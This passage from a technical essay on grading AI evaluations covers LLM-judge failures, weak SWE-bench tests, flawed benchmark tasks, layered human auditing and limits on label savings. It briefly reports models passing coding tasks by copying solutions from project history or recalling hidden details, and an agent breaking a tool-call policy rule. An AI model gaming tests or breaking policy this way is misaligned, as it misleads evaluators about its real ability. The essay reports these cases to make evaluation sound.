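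In the worst case, the judge's errors can completely reverse the ranking of models. Suppose each question has two options, the judge's own answers serve as the key, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where correct answers are marked wrong, so better models score lower.

### A failure rate of zero

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language-model judge scored each test conversation, and an automatic gate then passed or failed it. Human reviewers read the transcripts separately. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had passed every conversation. Across all batches the gate caught about 18%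 of the recurring problems.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can't raise a reported failure rate of zero. If a judge accepts every answer, measured accuracy is 1 and the corrected accuracy is (1 − a)/(1 − a − b). When J is positive, this is at least 1, so the corrected failure rate is still zero once accuracy is capped at 1.

Independent evidence about the judge can still put an upper limit on the true failure rate. With no failures reported in 100 conversations, the 95% upper limit on the reported rate is 3.7%. If the judge were known to catch a fifth of bad conversations, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 19%. But on this batch it caught none of the confirmed defects, so its Youden's J was zero at best and no such limit was available.

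When the reported rate is above zero, the correction can be large. If a gate fails 10% of conversations, catches a fifth of the bad ones and never fails a good one, then half of all conversations are bad. Zhang and colleagues give such figures only as illustrations, because they counted recurring problems rather than bad conversations and did not measure how often the gate failed good ones.

The gate's record is also weak evidence of how well the judge could detect defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, and 113 of the 114 conversations lost marks under brand voice. These scores did not affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response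 or broke a fixed rule.

An audit should therefore compare human labels with the final marks that enter the metric. Auditing the judge's written comments instead would have made this system look much better than it was. The audit should check confident answers especially closely, because a small high-confidence bin can easily have an acceptance rate of 100%, and the verdicts alone can't show whether that rate is correct.

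### How mechanical checks work and fail

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend tasks that allow a mechanical check because it always gives the same answer the same mark and doesn't require anyone to choose a prompt or cut-off, although it can still be wrong.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A wrong program passes if no test exercises the faulty part. In one SWE-bench task, a database password had to be converted to text before use. The tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

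Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found that example while strengthening the tests for SWE-bench Verified. They used language models to write tests for code that the original tests had missed, and to create plausible but wrong patches that the new tests had to reject. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. If that agent had stated 79% confidence on every task, it would have looked well calibrated under the original tests when it was overconfident by about 17 percentage points.

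The 19.8% is the share of passing patches that were wrong, not the false acceptance rate. Thirty agents made 15,000 attempts at the 500 tasks, and 3,959 of those attempts failed the original tests. If all 3,959 were wrong, then 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches passed the original tests, a false acceptance rate of 36%. Some of the newly rejected patches may be correct, since a generated test can require an unimportant detail. Yu and colleagues included steps to find and loosen such tests.

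Other estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) reports 15.7%, but only for 26 tasks already known to have weak tests. Tests from programming contests seem to be better, since the people who write them try to catch wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that of 216 programs that passed contest-style tests but differed from the known solution, 4 (1.9%) were wrong.

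Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the tasks. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, so a correct patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that were not in the description.

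The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model can pass some of them by recalling the original project. For example, one test required a parameter name that the task description did not specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled the name from a software release.

SWE-bench Verified therefore has both kinds of error, which may partly cancel in the overall score but not in each bin.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. The first review found low-coverage tests, which can let incomplete solutions pass, in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers found them in 9.4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI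 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models passed by copying the solution from the project's history. The copied patch is correct, but the model's success and confidence are weak evidence about tasks where no solution is available to copy.

For mathematics, a program can test symbolic equality by subtracting one expression from the other and trying to simplify the difference to zero. This test would reject the correct answer cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)) from the opening example if the program didn't find the half-angle identity, so evaluating both expressions at several random values of n is a useful second test. The program also has to find and read the final answer, which the mechanical check in *KCSAT-ML* often failed to do.

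For agents, a program can inspect the final state of the system. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, which shows whether the agent booked the right flight or refunded the right order. This check doesn't cover the steps the agent took, so it misses violations like Claude's breach of the rule about tool calls. If "correct" includes following the policy, the database check is too lenient, and each rule needs a separate check. If only the outcome matters, the judge's prompt should leave the policy out.

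Every mechanical check also depends on a correct reference answer. When that answer is wrong, as some are in *Humanity's Last Exam*, an exact comparison rejects every correct answer.

### A layered procedure

A program, a judge and human reviewers can grade the same test in layers:

1. Run the mechanical check on every answer. Decide in advance which of its results are final. An exact match is usually reliable evidence that an answer is correct, but a failed match is weak evidence that it is wrong. With unit tests, an agent that fails because of a missing function name may still be right.
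2. Give the remaining answers to a judge with the reference, and preferably to a second judge from another company. If the references are incomplete, a grader that also retrieves evidence, such as FactForm, may be better.
3. Have people label a random sample from every group, including answers that the mechanical check settled.
4. Have people label all the confident answers on which the graders disagree, or a large share of them.
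5. Weight each human label by the inverse of the answer's chance of selection.

Suppose 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.9. Exact match settles 400 of them as correct, and two judges grade the other 600.

| Group | Answers | Labelled by people | Found correct | Weight | Estimated correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 400 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Both judges accept | 250 | 50 | 47 | 5 | 235 |
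| Both judges reject | 290 | 58 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Judges disagree | 60 | 60 | 33 | 1 | 33 |
| All | 1,000 | 208 | 124 | | 688 |

The estimated accuracy is 68.8%, so the model is overconfident by about 21 points. Without weights, accuracy would seem to be 124/208, or 60%, because the disputed answers are overrepresented.

The 95% margin for these 1,000 answers is about ±2.2 points, compared with ±5.6 for 208 labels drawn at random from the whole bin. The smaller margin assumes that every exact match is correct. The audit found no errors among 40 of them, but their error rate could still be as high as about 9%, so the evaluator should audit more of them unless earlier audits of similar questions have shown exact matches to be reliable.

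Disputed answers deserve extra labels because grading errors are often concentrated among them. In Li's study, GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of the SWE-bench patches and could see the official solution but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. It disagreed with the test result on 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, and on 49% of the passing patches that most judges had rejected. It disagreed on only 3% of the patches where the judges and the tests all agreed. GPT-5.5 may make some of the same mistakes as the judges, so these figures can help decide which patches people should check, but they don't measure how often the tests were wrong.

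Checking only the items on which graders disagree is not enough, because graders can share mistakes. Oversampling disagreements doesn't always improve precision either. Li simulated audits of 80 tasks to compare two agent versions, with extra labels for tasks on which the judge gave the versions different verdicts. The 95% intervals averaged 15.0 points wide, compared with 14.2 for PPI++ with a plain random sample.

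### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on the savings. Suppose an evaluator has some human labels from a random sample and any number of yes-or-no judge verdicts, and wants an unbiased estimate of accuracy. At best, the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by

1/(1 − r²)

where r² is the squared correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. PPI++ reaches this limit with unlimited verdicts.

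If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is correct, r² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. An evaluator who would need 400 human labels without a judge still needs at least 200 with one, no matter how many verdicts the judge gives.

Judges that agree with the truth equally often can differ in how close they come to this limit. The table shows three judges grading 100 answers from a model that gets 90 right. Each judge agrees with the truth on 90 of the answers.

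| Judge's mistakes | r² | Value of 100 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 10 wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accepts 5 wrong answers, rejects 5 correct ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| Rejects 10 correct answers | 0.44 | 180 |

By symmetry, the same limit applies on hard benchmarks. If a model gets 10% of questions right, a judge must grade more than 90% of the model's answers correctly before it can help more than doubling the number of labels would. The limit also applies within each confidence bin, so a judge may save many labels in the middle bins but few in a top bin where nearly every answer is correct.

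Dorner and colleagues also tested how many trusted labels judges could save in practice. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, they used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's gain stayed below two for every model it judged. Using a judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain somewhat, but it stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the graded model.

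The limit is looser when grading is easier than answering. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the graded model, the maximum gain is 2/ε, so a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could make 100 labels worth up to 800. A correct reference can make a judge's mistakes this rare relative to the model's, which is why the layered example could save so many labels. For open-ended work without a reference, an evaluator should plan to collect at least half as many human labels as they would need without a judge.

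Later work refines this limit. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends an r² of at least 0.4, which made the human sample worth about 1.5 times its size in simulations. Li shows that the gain is usually smaller when comparing two versions of an agent, because the versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks and the judge helps only by detecting the few differences. On SWE-bench, the maximum gain averaged 1.13 for a single version's success rate and 1.08 for the difference between two versions. In audits of 80 tasks, using the judge narrowed the interval by only about 5%.

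The theorem assumes that the evaluator fixes the sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies rankings in which the evaluator uses earlier results to choose which models to show human raters. In this setting, a judge can reduce how often the evaluator has to sample expensive or weak models, but the evaluator could phase out human ratings for some models only if the judge were perfect.
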